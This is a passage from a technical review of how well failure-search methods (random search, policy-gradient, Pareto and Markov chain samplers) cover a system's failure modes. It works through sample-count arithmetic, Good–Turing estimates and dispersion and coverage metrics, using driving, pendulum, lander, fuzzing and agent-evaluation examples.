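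They also explain why adding a diversity bonus to the reward may not work for long. Suppose the bonus ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.5. Once more than half of the answers are correct, an incorrect answer always scores below average, however unusual it is, and training makes it less likely. A set-based score can still credit that answer if it appears alongside correct ones. The number of strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed roughly level with an added bonus, and rose with the set-based score.

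The model that grouped answers for the reward also counted these strategies, so the rise partly shows that training improved the quantity it rewarded. Results on new problems are better evidence. The set-based method solved more problems as the number of attempts grew, with gains of up to 20%, while both versions of GRPO solved fewer than the untrained model from 32 attempts onwards.

None of these experiments searched for failures, and how well the method would work for red teaming depends on which attacks count as different. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, rewards for randomness changed the wording of attacks but not their strategies, much as *PIPETTE* found for other diversity rewards. A set-based score that counts every rewording as distinct would have the same weakness. *SPIRAL* (2026) trains on a set-based objective that needs no separate measure of diversity, but its task is reasoning,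 where several attempts contribute to one answer. A failure search has no final answer to score, so it still needs a way to tell failures apart.

Changing the score also can't help with a mode that the search never draws. In the two-corner example, ordinary disturbances reach the corners so rarely that a search starting with those disturbances will almost never draw both corners in the same set. If it finds one corner first and moves towards it, it becomes even less likely to draw the other.

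## Whether random search collapses or only runs out of samples

A policy-gradient search that has found one corner becomes less likely to draw the other. Random search can't get stuck in this way, because it draws every disturbance from the same distribution whatever the earlier trials found. Over many trials, it finds failure modes in proportion to their probability under that distribution, so a mode twice as likely as another turns up about twice as often, however long the search runs. In the three-choice example, training turned the same two-to-one ratio into 50 to one.

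A short random search may find only one kind of failure, and its results then look just like those of a collapsed search. The random search will eventually find the missing kinds if it runs more trials, but further training makes them rarer in a collapsed search.

### How many trials a failure mode takes

If each trial has probability p of hitting a mode, all n trials miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the mode at least once is therefore

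1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a system has one failure mode with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another with a probability of 1 in 100,000:

| Trials | Expected failures, common mode | Expected failures, rare mode | Chance of finding the rare mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 300 | 3 | 95% |

After 10,000 trials, the tester will typically have about ten failures, all of the common kind. This reflects too few trials rather than a collapse, and the search needs 30 times as many.

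A search needs about 3/p independent trials for a 95% chance of finding a mode that each trial hits with probability p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red teaming. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one harmful answer. For rarer harms, a test that finds no failures is weak evidence. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass a 520-prompt test 77% as often as a model that fails on one in 2,000.

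In the two-corner example, each random trial has a 3.6 in a million chance of failure. The comparison by Delecki and colleagues used a budget of 50,000 trials, which would give random search only a 17% chance of finding any failure here. The chance of finding both corners is below 1%, and 95% of the random searches that find any failure find only one corner. Random search needs about 2 million trials for a 95% chance of finding both.

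The number of failures found is a better guide than the number of trials. If two modes are equally likely, a random search's first five failures will all belong to the same mode 6% of the time, and its first ten only 0.2% of the time. Random search could not plausibly have produced search A's 1,000 failures in the right corner. But ten failures of one kind are only weak evidence against a mode that accounts for 1% of failures, because ten failures would miss it 90% of the time.

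Running more trials is a simple remedy, but it often takes too much computing time. The 2 billion random simulations of the spacecraft lander took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

### When random search covers more than an optimiser

Where failures are common, random search can cover them better than a search that uses feedback. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) compares random search with Pareto-based search, which optimizes several scores at once. One test beats another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. Pareto-based search looks for the Pareto set, which contains the tests that no other test beats.

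Sorokin and colleagues tested two systems. The first was an industrial automated parking system, run in a simulator. A pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle into the car's path, and the tester varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian sets off. The two scores are how close the car comes to the pedestrian and how fast it is moving at that moment. A test fails if the car is both too close and too fast, and they used three increasingly strict definitions of failure. The second system was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The tester shifts the strokes of a 5 until the network misreads it.

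They compared random search with three Pareto-based methods. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm, and OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidate tests towards the best ones found so far. The third is a diversified version of NSGA-II that also scores candidates by their distance from earlier finds and replaces the worst candidates with random ones.

To measure coverage, they ran the parking system on a regular grid of 15,625 tests and used the ones that failed as the reference set. Their measure, Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), is the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest failure the search found:

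CID = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N,

where N is the number of reference failures and dᵢ is the distance for the i-th one. Lower is better. In the two-corner example, search A would have a CID of a little over 3, because half of the reference failures are more than six units from anything it found. Search B's would be close to zero.

The table shows the average CID on the parking system over ten runs of 2,000 simulations each.

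| Failure definition | Share of grid that fails | Random search | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the lowest average every time. Its lead over plain NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loose and medium definitions but not the strict one. On the digits, it beat all three methods under every definition.

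Random search did this with far fewer failures. In one run under the loose definition, it found 89 failures, while NSGA-II found 429. An extra failure can lower a search's CID but never raise it, so the larger number should have helped NSGA-II. NSGA-II found its first failure sooner, after an average of 1.5 iterations compared with 5 for random search. It is therefore the better choice for showing that the system can fail, but random search is better for showing where the failures are.

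Adding a diversity term to NSGA-II closed 60.6% of its CID gap with random search on the parking system and 43.7% on the digits, an average of 52.1%. The diversified version still did not beat random search under any definition.

The experiment's design favoured random search. The reference set that CID uses comes from an evenly spaced grid, and random search presumably drew evenly from the same ranges, so its samples were spread almost the same way as the reference points. The ranking might have been different if the reference set had reflected how fast people really walk and drive in car parks.

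The failures were also common. Even under the strict definition, 2,000 random trials should produce about eight failures, and the run that Sorokin and colleagues plotted produced ten. In the two-corner example, most random searches of 50,000 trials would find no failures, so CID couldn't be computed for them. Random search's average lead over NSGA-II stays at about 0.16 under all three definitions and only becomes noisier, although Sorokin and colleagues say that it shrinks as failures become rarer. The lead must disappear once failures are so rare that random search finds none.

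### The argument from dimensions

Sorokin and colleagues also argue that Pareto-based search can't cover failures well in principle. If each test is plotted by its two parking scores, the failures fill an area. Any point inside that area has a better one beside it, so the Pareto set is at most a curve along the edge and can't fill the area. They argue that the same holds in the space of disturbances, where the Pareto set always has fewer dimensions than the failure region.

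This doesn't settle how well a search covers the failure region. Any finite list of tests, including the 89 failures from random search, is a set of points and has dimension zero. Coverage depends on how far the other failures are from the nearest point on the list, and a curve that winds through a region can pass close to everything in it. The argument also depends on the scores. If they recorded only whether a test failed, no failure would beat another, and the Pareto set would be the whole failure region.

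The argument also does not directly predict the experimental result, because it describes the final Pareto set, while Sorokin and colleagues computed CID from every failure a search found along the way.

The argument is more convincing in a weaker form, which is that Pareto-based search spends few trials on milder failures, even if they have a different cause. If the car hits the pedestrian slowly in one test and comes just as close at higher speed in another, the search keeps the second and looks for similar tests. An objective with one best answer causes the same problem, but here the best answers form a curve instead of a single point.

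### The same crash and the same conversation

An accurate failure predictor can narrow a search even further. In a simulated-car experiment by Xu and colleagues, most of the genetic algorithm's failures were exact copies of recorded ones. The researchers suggest that the predictor had learned the dangerous area around each recorded crash so precisely that nothing drove the search out of it, and small changes to the road kept reproducing the same crash. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it.

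The method that avoided getting stuck around one failure was close to random search. It drew each road independently, without using earlier failures, and used the predictor only to choose which roads to simulate. Without the predictor, random search found fewer than one new failure per 50 tests on the car.

On the parking task, random search found an average of 0.5 new failures in 50 draws, about what we would expect when 1.4% of scenarios fail, so it ran out of samples rather than collapsing. A search that repeatedly adjusted a recorded failure found more than twice as many new failures as the 6.6 found by fresh draws ranked with the same predictor. Feedback therefore does not always trap a search, and an unguided search is rarely a serious alternative when only 50 tests are available.

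A similar shortage appears in tests of customer-service agents, where a language model talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings or orders. Testers usually run each task several times from the beginning, which is a form of random search because the runs for a given task are independent draws.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduces an alternative called DIVERT. It saves the conversation state before each customer message. A language model then picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most and writes three replacements. DIVERT selects the one least similar to the original, measured by embeddings, and continues the conversation from there. The table shows how many airline tasks failed at least once.

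| Full restarts per task | Failing tasks, restarts only | Failing tasks, with 8 added branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 44 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 |
| 6 | 40 | 46 |

Adding branches uses more tokens (the word pieces that language models process), but it also exposed more failing tasks when total token use was similar. Six restarts used 1.1 million tokens and exposed 40 failing tasks, while two restarts with four branches used 1.0 million and exposed 43.

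The search may level off at 40 because it has too few samples, rather than because it has reached a limit. If a task fails in 5% of conversations, six restarts have a 26% chance of exposing the failure, and 59 are needed for a 95% chance. Independent draws first find the tasks that fail often, so later draws find fewer new ones.

DIVERT addresses this by changing the distribution of conversations it samples. With 12 conversations per task, restarts alone exposed an average of 78 failing tasks across the airline, retail and telecom tests. Replacing four restarts with branches lowered the average to 75 when the customer carried on as before, but raised it to 81 when DIVERT chose a new customer reply. The small gain therefore comes from the new replies. These replies also make the results less representative, because real customers may rarely give them. The study counted how many tasks failed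 but not how many kinds of failure it found.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A tester can use the failures already found to estimate how often unseen kinds would turn up. Good–Turing estimation does this by counting the types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next draw is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

Suppose a random search has found 40 failures of eight types, and three of these types have appeared only once. Dividing 3 by 40 gives an estimate that about 7.5% of further failures will be of types the tester hasn't seen. Applying the same formula to all trials instead of only failures, with a safe outcome counted as one more type, estimates the chance that the next trial reveals a new type of failure.

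*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind the estimate. In n + 1 draws, a type with probability p appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the first n draws miss the type and the next one hits it. Summing this over all types gives the expected chance that the next draw is a type not seen before. The tester doesn't need to know how many types exist or how likely each one is.

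Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet recorded. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing. He ran a fuzzer on an image-reading program and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was below one in a million.

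The fuzzer had found no crashes. A first crash would also count as a new species, so the estimate serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends this use when a test campaign has found no errors.

Good–Turing estimates the probability that the next sample will be a new type, but not how many types are left to find. If that probability is 1%, there could be one failure mode left or a hundred. To estimate the number, Böhme used the Chao1 formula, which adds a² / 2b to the number of types found, where a is the number of types seen once and b the number seen twice. His counts after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400 paths, and his counts after 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

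*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) suggests that the number of named types of language-model error grows with the logarithm of the number of failures. At its estimated rates, ten times as many failures would add two to four types. The evidence is three published lists of error types, each from a collection of a single size, and the paper acknowledges that they don't prove the pattern. As a better test, it proposes drawing many subsamples from one collection of failures and plotting the number of types against subsample size. A tester could do the same with any list of failures. If the curve is still rising at the end, more draws would probably find more types.

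The Good–Turing estimate is too coarse to rule out rare modes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent draws is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true value. For 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points. In the example with the common and the rare mode, a typical 10,000 trials give ten failures of one type and none of the other. No failure type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the rare mode is still there.

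The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures into types. If the tester counts ten near-copies of one failure among the 40 as ten separate types, the number of types seen once rises from three to 13 and the estimate rises from 7.5% to 32.5%. Sorting too coarsely lowers the estimate, because it can hide a new mode inside an old type.

The most important assumption here is that the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Search A's 1,000 failures are all of one type, so the estimate of what is unseen is zero, although half of the system's failures are in the other corner. The estimate describes what the same search would produce next, and a collapsed search would produce more failures of the same type.

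Böhme's fuzzer also uses feedback, and he notes that his estimates cover only the inputs it can generate. His forecasts of how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach were close in most of his checks. But ten minutes into the run, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, and the fuzzer reached 83.3% after finding a way into new parts of the program.

A tester therefore needs a separate set of independent draws to find out what a feedback-driven search has missed. In the two-corner example, random search would need about 2.7 million trials to find even ten failures.

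## Dispersion as a measure of how much of the failure space was reached

When independent draws are that hard to obtain, a tester can at least measure how widely the known failures are spread. Dispersion, a measure from numerical analysis, uses only distances, so the tester doesn't need a list of failure modes.

### The largest gap

LaValle (2020), in *Dispersion definition*, gives the classical version. For a set of samples P in a space X, the dispersion is

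δ(P) = the largest value, over all places x in X, of the distance from x to its nearest sample.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball centered in the space that contains no sample, so lower dispersion means better coverage. If the space is the interval from 0 to 1 and the samples are at 0.1 and 0.9, the point farthest from its nearest sample is 0.5, and the dispersion is 0.4. If both samples are at 0.9, the farthest point is 0, and the dispersion is 0.9.

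*Quasi Monte Carlo methods and the dispersion of point sequences* describes the problem that made dispersion useful, which is finding the maximum of a function by evaluating it at a sequence of points and keeping the highest value. The true maximum lies within the dispersion δ of some sample, so if the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the highest value found is too low by at most Lδ. Similarly, in testing, if robustness changes by at most L per unit of disturbance and every test has a robustness above Lδ, no disturbance in the space can cause a failure. This guarantee requires the dispersion of all tests, including the safe ones, and a value for L that a black-box tester rarely has.

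Discrepancy is a related measure that compares each subregion's share of the points with its share of the space's volume. It is the largest absolute difference between the two shares over all subregions. Since there are infinitely many subregions, *Adaptive random testing based on distribution metrics* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2009) approximates discrepancy with 1,000 random rectangles.

Repeating a failure can raise discrepancy but doesn't change dispersion. Ten samples at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 have a dispersion of 0.05 and a discrepancy of 0.1. Adding 90 more samples at 0.95 leaves the dispersion at 0.05 but raises the discrepancy to 0.91, because a tiny interval around 0.95 now holds 91% of the samples. A search that reaches every region once and then repeats one failure therefore keeps its low dispersion, which is the right result for a tester who wants to know whether anything was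 missed.

In *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* (2020), LaValle notes that low discrepancy implies low dispersion, but not the reverse. A square grid leaves only small gaps, but a thin strip along one of its rows contains many points and almost no area. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data for aircraft systems. A sample in every bin of a parameter's range shows that the data span the range, but not that the frequencies are reliable, so the paper recommends using both kinds of measure.

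### From software tests to robot controllers

Software testers use these measures to spread their tests out. Inputs that make a faulty program fail usually lie close together, so inputs near a passed test will probably pass too. The standard version of adaptive random testing therefore draws ten random inputs and runs the one farthest from its nearest earlier test. Adaptive random testing generally reaches a first failure in fewer tests than random testing, and its advantage is clearest when the failure region is small and the program has few inputs.

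Chen and colleagues instead chose each test by its effect on discrepancy or dispersion. They simulated a single failure region, placed at random in a space of one to four dimensions. Choosing by discrepancy alone was only slightly better than random testing. Choosing by dispersion alone was usually worse, and in one or two dimensions it often hardly found the failure region.

The cause was their definition of dispersion as the largest distance from any test to its nearest neighbor. This distance reflects the size of the largest gap when tests are evenly spread, but it is also small when they sit in tight clusters. Tests at 0.10, 0.11, 0.89 and 0.90 have a dispersion of 0.01 by this definition and 0.39 by the classical one. The program therefore placed its tests in clusters. The 1,000 failures that search A found in one corner could also score well by this definition. Both measures were more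 useful as a supplement to the standard rule, which they improved when the failure region was large and the space had more dimensions.

*Adaptive RRTs for Validating Hybrid Robotic Control Systems* (Esposito, Kim and Kumar, 2004) introduced dispersion to the validation of robot controllers. An RRT, or rapidly exploring random tree, is a tree of simulated states. To grow it, the program picks a random target state, finds the nearest state already in the tree, and looks for a disturbance that moves the system from that state towards the target. The resulting state becomes a new branch. Dispersion measures how well the tree fills the space. Because its exact value is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be determined by a single remote gap, Esposito and colleagues averaged over a grid of points instead.

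They also had to deal with states that no disturbance can produce. If the robot can reach only a tenth of the space, coverage stays low however long the search runs, and a search set to stop only at high coverage never ends. They therefore tracked growth, the increase in coverage per added sample, and stopped the search when growth became small.

### The averaged score

In their 2023 study, Delecki and colleagues applied the averaged form to failures only:

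C = 1 − (1/n) × Σ min(dⱼ, g)/g.

Here n is the number of grid points, g is the spacing between neighbouring grid points, and dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest failure. Each grid point adds 0 to the sum if a failure lies exactly on it and 1 if no failure is closer than g. The minimum caps the distance at g, so a grid point far from any failure counts no more than one just out of range. The paper calls C "mean dispersion", but it runs in the opposite direction from classical dispersion. C is 1 when every grid point has a failure on it and 0 when no failure is closer than g to any of them.

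On the interval from 0 to 1 with 11 grid points spaced 0.1 apart, a hundred failures at 0.9 cover one grid point. The neighbours at 0.8 and 1.0 are a full 0.1 away, so they count as uncovered, and the score is 1/11, or about 0.09. One failure at 0.1 and one at 0.9 cover two grid points and score 2/11, or about 0.18. Two different failures therefore score higher than a hundred copies of one, as a tester would want.

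But suppose the system fails only at 0.1 and 0.9. The second search has then found every failure, yet its score is still 0.18 because nine grid points lie where the system is safe. Since C is a share of the disturbance space rather than of the failures, a low value doesn't show that the search missed any failures, and scores for two different systems aren't comparable. C can still rank two searches on the same system.

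### What the 2023 study measured

To sample from the whole failure distribution, Delecki and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses gradients. From the current sequence of disturbances, the sampler starts in a random direction and takes many small steps, and the gradients bend its path towards more probable sequences. It moves much farther this way than it would by making small random changes, but it needs gradients, so it is not a black-box search.

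A safe run has zero probability under the failure distribution, so the sampler has no gradient to follow. Delecki and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty of Δ²/(2ε) from the log-likelihood of each safe run, where Δ is the distance by which the run missed failure. For Δ = 1, the penalty is 5 when ε = 0.1 and 50 when ε = 0.01. A larger ε makes it easier for the sampler to move between modes, but more of its samples are then near misses rather than failures. Because a single chain may still stay in one mode, they ran many chains from different starting points, with 1,000 samples each.

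They tested three systems:

- a pendulum balanced by a neural network, with a random torque at each of 50 time steps (10 chains);
- the crosswalk scenario with one car and one pedestrian (20 chains);
- a lunar lander with noisy readings of its altitude, horizontal speed and rotation, which failed if it touched down faster than 6 metres per second (30 chains).

The lander had several isolated failure modes, so an optimiser first picked a promising starting point for each chain.

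The study compared this sampler with random search and with Particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that doesn't use gradients. In its tables, PG stands for Particle Gibbs, not policy gradient. Every method drew the same number of samples on each system: 10,000 for the pendulum, 20,000 for the crosswalk and 30,000 for the lander. Multiplying these by the failure rates gives the number of failures behind each score.

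| System | Method | Failure rate | Failures (approx.) | Mean log-likelihood | Minutes | Score C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Gradient-based | 0.98 | 9,800 | −24.66 | 22 | 0.75 |
| Pendulum | Particle Gibbs | 0.0002 | 2 | −21.42 | 27 | 0.00021 |
| Pendulum | Random search | 0.003 | 30 | −18.44 | 2 | 0.024 |
| Crosswalk | Gradient-based | 0.78 | 15,600 | −2.01 | 40 | 0.02 |
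| Crosswalk | Particle Gibbs | 0.17 | 3,400 | −0.71 | 40 | 0.00001 |
| Crosswalk | Random search | 0.0005 | 10 | −12.05 | 3 | 0.000000001 |
| Lander | Gradient-based | 0.16 | 4,800 | 1.68 | 375 | 0.21 |
| Lander | Particle Gibbs | 0.00024 | 7 | 1.80 | 810 | 0.0032 |
| Lander | Random search | 0.00003 | 1 | 2.34 | 13 | 0.000015 |

The gradient-based sampler has the highest score on every system, and Delecki and colleagues conclude that it finds more diverse failures. But on the pendulum and the lander, it also found hundreds or thousands of times as many failures as the other methods, and two failures can't cover much of any grid. Per failure, random search on the pendulum scored about ten times as high as the gradient-based sampler. Scoring per failure favors methods that found few failures, since later failures often land near earlier ones, but it rules out reading random search's 0.024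 as a sign that it had collapsed.

A shortage of failures can't explain Particle Gibbs's low score on the crosswalk problem. It found more than a fifth as many failures as the gradient-based sampler but scored only a two-thousandth as high. If the 3,400 figure is right, this is good evidence of collapse. Random search scored even lower, but it found only about ten failures, so its score is weak evidence of collapse.

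The same table contradicts the 3,400. It lists 0.0065 failures per second for Particle Gibbs on the crosswalk, which comes to 16 failures over 40 minutes. If it found only 16, its score per failure would be about half that of the gradient-based sampler, and the shortage of failures would explain nearly all of the gap in their scores. Both figures could be correct if the 3,400 includes repeats and the 16 counts only distinct failures, because a Markov chain records its current point again whenever it rejects a move. This is only a guess, and it would still mean that the sampler had collapsed.

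The figures for random search also conflict. Its failures per second imply between 130 and 155 failures on each system, rather than the reported 30, 10 and 1. With the implied count for the pendulum, the three methods' scores per failure differ by at most a factor of about two and a half, while their failure counts range from 2 to about 10,000. The pendulum scores would then measure little more than the number of failures.

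The plots in the paper are better evidence of variety than the scores. On the pendulum, the gradient-based sampler found many falls in both directions, and in some of those in the positive direction the pendulum paused before falling. On the crosswalk, the other two methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise, while the gradient-based sampler also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course. Some of these were the familiar, unavoidable kind in which the pedestrian walks into a stopped car.

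However, high coverage does not mean that the sampler found the modes in the right proportions, because C is the same whether a mode has ten samples or ten thousand in the same places. The pendulum's falls had a mean log-likelihood of −28.1 in the positive direction and −17.4 in the negative one. For the overall mean to be −24.66, about 68% of the sampled falls must have been in the positive direction, even though these were individually much less likely. That is roughly what would happen if seven of the ten chains had started on that side and stayed there.

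### Equal numbers of failures

The effect of the failure count is easy to calculate for the 11-point grid. Suppose that the system fails everywhere between 0 and 1 and that a search draws its failures evenly from the whole interval, so it can't be collapsing. Its expected score still depends heavily on when it stops:

| Failures found | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
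| 30 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

A collapsed search with 1,000 failures, all between 0.85 and 0.95, covers the grid point at 0.9 almost completely and its two neighbours by half, for a score of about 0.18. An even search with two failures scores 0.17. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a collapsed search from one that has barely begun.

The remedy is to compare equal numbers of failures. A tester can draw 30 at random from the gradient-based sampler's 9,800 pendulum failures, compute C, repeat this many times, and compare the average with the score for random search's 30 failures. If the gradient-based sampler still scores higher, its failures are more spread out. This comparison is uninformative when one search has only two failures, as Particle Gibbs did, so that search has to run longer.

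Plotting C against the number of failures is better still. The curve for the even search keeps rising towards 1, while the one for the collapsed search levels off near 0.18 after a few failures. This is the growth measure of Esposito and colleagues applied to failures. A flat curve shows that more of the same search won't help, but it doesn't show whether anything is left to find, because the curve can also flatten when the search has covered every failure region.

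Comparing methods at equal numbers of failures hides differences in efficiency, which matter to a tester with limited computing time. On the pendulum, random search took 2 minutes and the gradient-based sampler took 22, so in 22 minutes random search would have found about 11 times as many failures. A fair report gives the score at equal failure counts, the score at equal computing time, and the counts. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to judge tests of self-driving cars in generated simulations, likewise recommends reporting coverage together with the number of valid failures, unique failure modes and duplicates.

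### Grid spacing and units

The grid is a choice, and it can decide which search wins. Compare one search that found failures at 0.1 and 0.9 with another that found three near-copies at 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92:

| Grid spacing | Grid points | Score, failures at 0.1 and 0.9 | Score, three near-copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

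With the finest grid the ranking reverses, because each near-copy lands on its own grid point. C then mostly counts failures that aren't exact duplicates. With a very coarse grid, one failure can partly cover two regions that engineers would regard as different. Before seeing the results, engineers should choose a spacing that matches the smallest difference that matters to them. A ranking that holds at several spacings is more trustworthy.

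Units cause a similar problem when a disturbance mixes different quantities. On the lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in the altitude reading and about 0.14 in the rotation rate reading. Without rescaling, a typical change in altitude reading therefore counts about seven times as much as a typical change in rotation rate reading, and failures that differ mainly in rotation look almost identical. Dividing each quantity by its standard deviation corrects this imbalance, but it gives typical changes in every sensor equal weight, although the controller may depend on one sensor far more than another.

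### Where the grid points should be

A grid over the whole disturbance space includes many places where the system never fails, which is why a complete search scored only 0.18 in the two-point example. If the grid contained only 0.1 and 0.9, each score would equal the share of failure modes found, which is 1 for the complete search and 0.5 for the search with a hundred failures at 0.9.

To limit the grid like this, a tester has to know roughly where the failures are. One way to estimate this is to combine the results of several searches. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), which compared tools for finding safety warnings that a language-model car assistant leaves out, pooled the failing inputs from all the tools to approximate the failure space and then measured how much of it each tool had covered. However, the grid leaves out any region that every tool missed, so adding a tool that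 reaches such a region can lower the others' scores even though what they found hasn't changed. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* compares the sampled failures with a separately collected set instead of using a grid. It measures nearest-neighbour coverage and how well the sampled failures match the common modes.

Limiting the grid also removes an incentive to find absurd failures, which count as much as plausible ones on a wide grid. The crosswalk failures from the gradient-based sampler had log-likelihoods with a standard deviation of 20, compared with 0.48 for Particle Gibbs, so some of the gradient-based sampler's extra coverage probably came from very unlikely disturbances. *WM-Cov* also warns that high coverage without a validity check may reward implausible events. A tester can leave out grid points below some likelihood or weight each point by its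 likelihood, although a weighted score will barely reflect whether the search found rare modes.

### A grid over fifty time steps

The pendulum's disturbance is a sequence of 50 torques, so a full grid has 50 dimensions. With only two values per time step, the grid would have 2⁵⁰ points, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and with ten values it would have 10⁵⁰. Both grids are too large to compute the distance from every point to 9,800 failures.

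Classical dispersion fails here as well. LaValle's *Making good grids* (2020) gives a lower bound for k samples in a space whose d coordinates each run from 0 to 1. If the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate, then

δ ≥ 1 / (2 × ⌊k^(1/d)⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down. In 50 dimensions, k^(1/50) is below 2 for any k under 2⁵⁰, so the bound is 1/2. A single sample in the centre already achieves that. By this measure, a million perfectly placed tests are no better than one, and the guarantee based on Lδ becomes useless.

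The reported score of 0.75 therefore can't come from a full grid with straight-line distance. In such a grid, a failure can be closer than g to at most 100 grid points. Even if each of the 9,800 failures covered 100 points completely, the score would be below one in a billion. The paper doesn't give the number of grid points or their spacing, and the README for Delecki and colleagues' released code doesn't describe the grid either.

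The grid may have covered the disturbance at a single time step. That would be easy to compute, and it would fit the gradient-based sampler's scores, which fall as the disturbance has more numbers per step: 0.75 for the pendulum (one), 0.21 for the lander (three) and 0.02 for the crosswalk (six). But it would lose the order of events, so a push to the left and then to the right would look the same as the reverse. To interpret or reproduce the scores, readers need to know which grid was used.

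Computing C at a random selection of grid points is feasible but uninformative. In 50 dimensions, a randomly placed failure is typically about 2g from the nearest grid point, so it adds nothing to the score. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), on how to show that tests cover a system's intended operating conditions, raises a further objection for certification: sampling gives coverage only in expectation, while aviation rules require completeness. It is more useful to describe each run with fewer numbers, such as the average torque in each of five one-second intervals. With four values per interval, the grid has 1,024 points. However, averaging may hide failures caused by a brief jolt.

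### Distance between disturbances and difference in behaviour

Even a perfect grid over disturbances would measure the wrong thing if different disturbances produce the same behaviour. Suppose the pendulum falls when a steady push of half a standard deviation per step is added to ordinary noise. Two disturbances that cause left falls, with independent noise, are then about 10 standard deviations apart, because small differences add up over 50 steps. One that causes a left fall and one that causes a right fall are about 12.2 apart. The direction of the fall, which is what an engineer cares about, increases the distance by only 22%, and the rest comes from noise that doesn't affect the outcome. A search that produced only left falls, each with fresh noise, would therefore look almost as varied as one that produced both.

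The opposite error also occurs when almost identical sensor noise leads to one collision through the tracker and another through weak braking. The two failures are close together in disturbance space, so they count as one.

It therefore often makes more sense to measure distances between behaviours. Esposito and colleagues did so from the start, since their tree grew through the robot's states. For the pendulum, the direction and time of the fall would be enough, and these two numbers need only a small grid. For the crosswalk, a tester could use the speed of the car and the position of the pedestrian at impact. The choice of descriptors determines what counts as different. Mazouni and colleagues found that their lander failures looked varied when described by first touchdown but repetitive when described by final state. Here too, the grid will contain combinations that can't occur, such as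 a fast impact by a car that has already stopped, so a tester should expect even a complete search to score below 1.

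## Measures that use a reference set, clusters or pairwise distances

A tester can measure diversity without a grid by comparing the failures a search found with other failures from a reference set, from the pooled results of several searches, or from the same search.

### The share of reference failures reached

The coverage figures that Delecki and colleagues reported for their five problems use a measure designed for image generators. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed it together with a companion measure called density. Each reference failure gets a neighbourhood that extends as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference failures. With N reference failures,

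coverage = (number of neighbourhoods that contain at least one found failure) / N.

Density counts how many neighbourhoods each of the M found failures lies in:

density = (sum of these counts) / (k × M).

Suppose the reference failures are at 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and k is 2. If a search returns a hundred failures at 0.905, they lie in all three neighbourhoods on the right and none on the left, so coverage is 0.5 and density is 3/2. If it returns one failure at 0.105 and one at 0.905, density is the same but coverage is 1. Coverage increases when the search reaches both groups, but not when it repeats a failure. Unlike Coverage Inverted Distance, it doesn't depend on how far away an unreached failure is.

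Density is less useful for finding missing modes. A failure outside every neighbourhood lowers density, even if it belongs to a mode that the reference set lacks. Failures in crowded regions can also offset useless ones. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with k = 2 in which two points lie in three neighbourhoods each and a third point lies in none. The density is 6/6 = 1, the ideal value.

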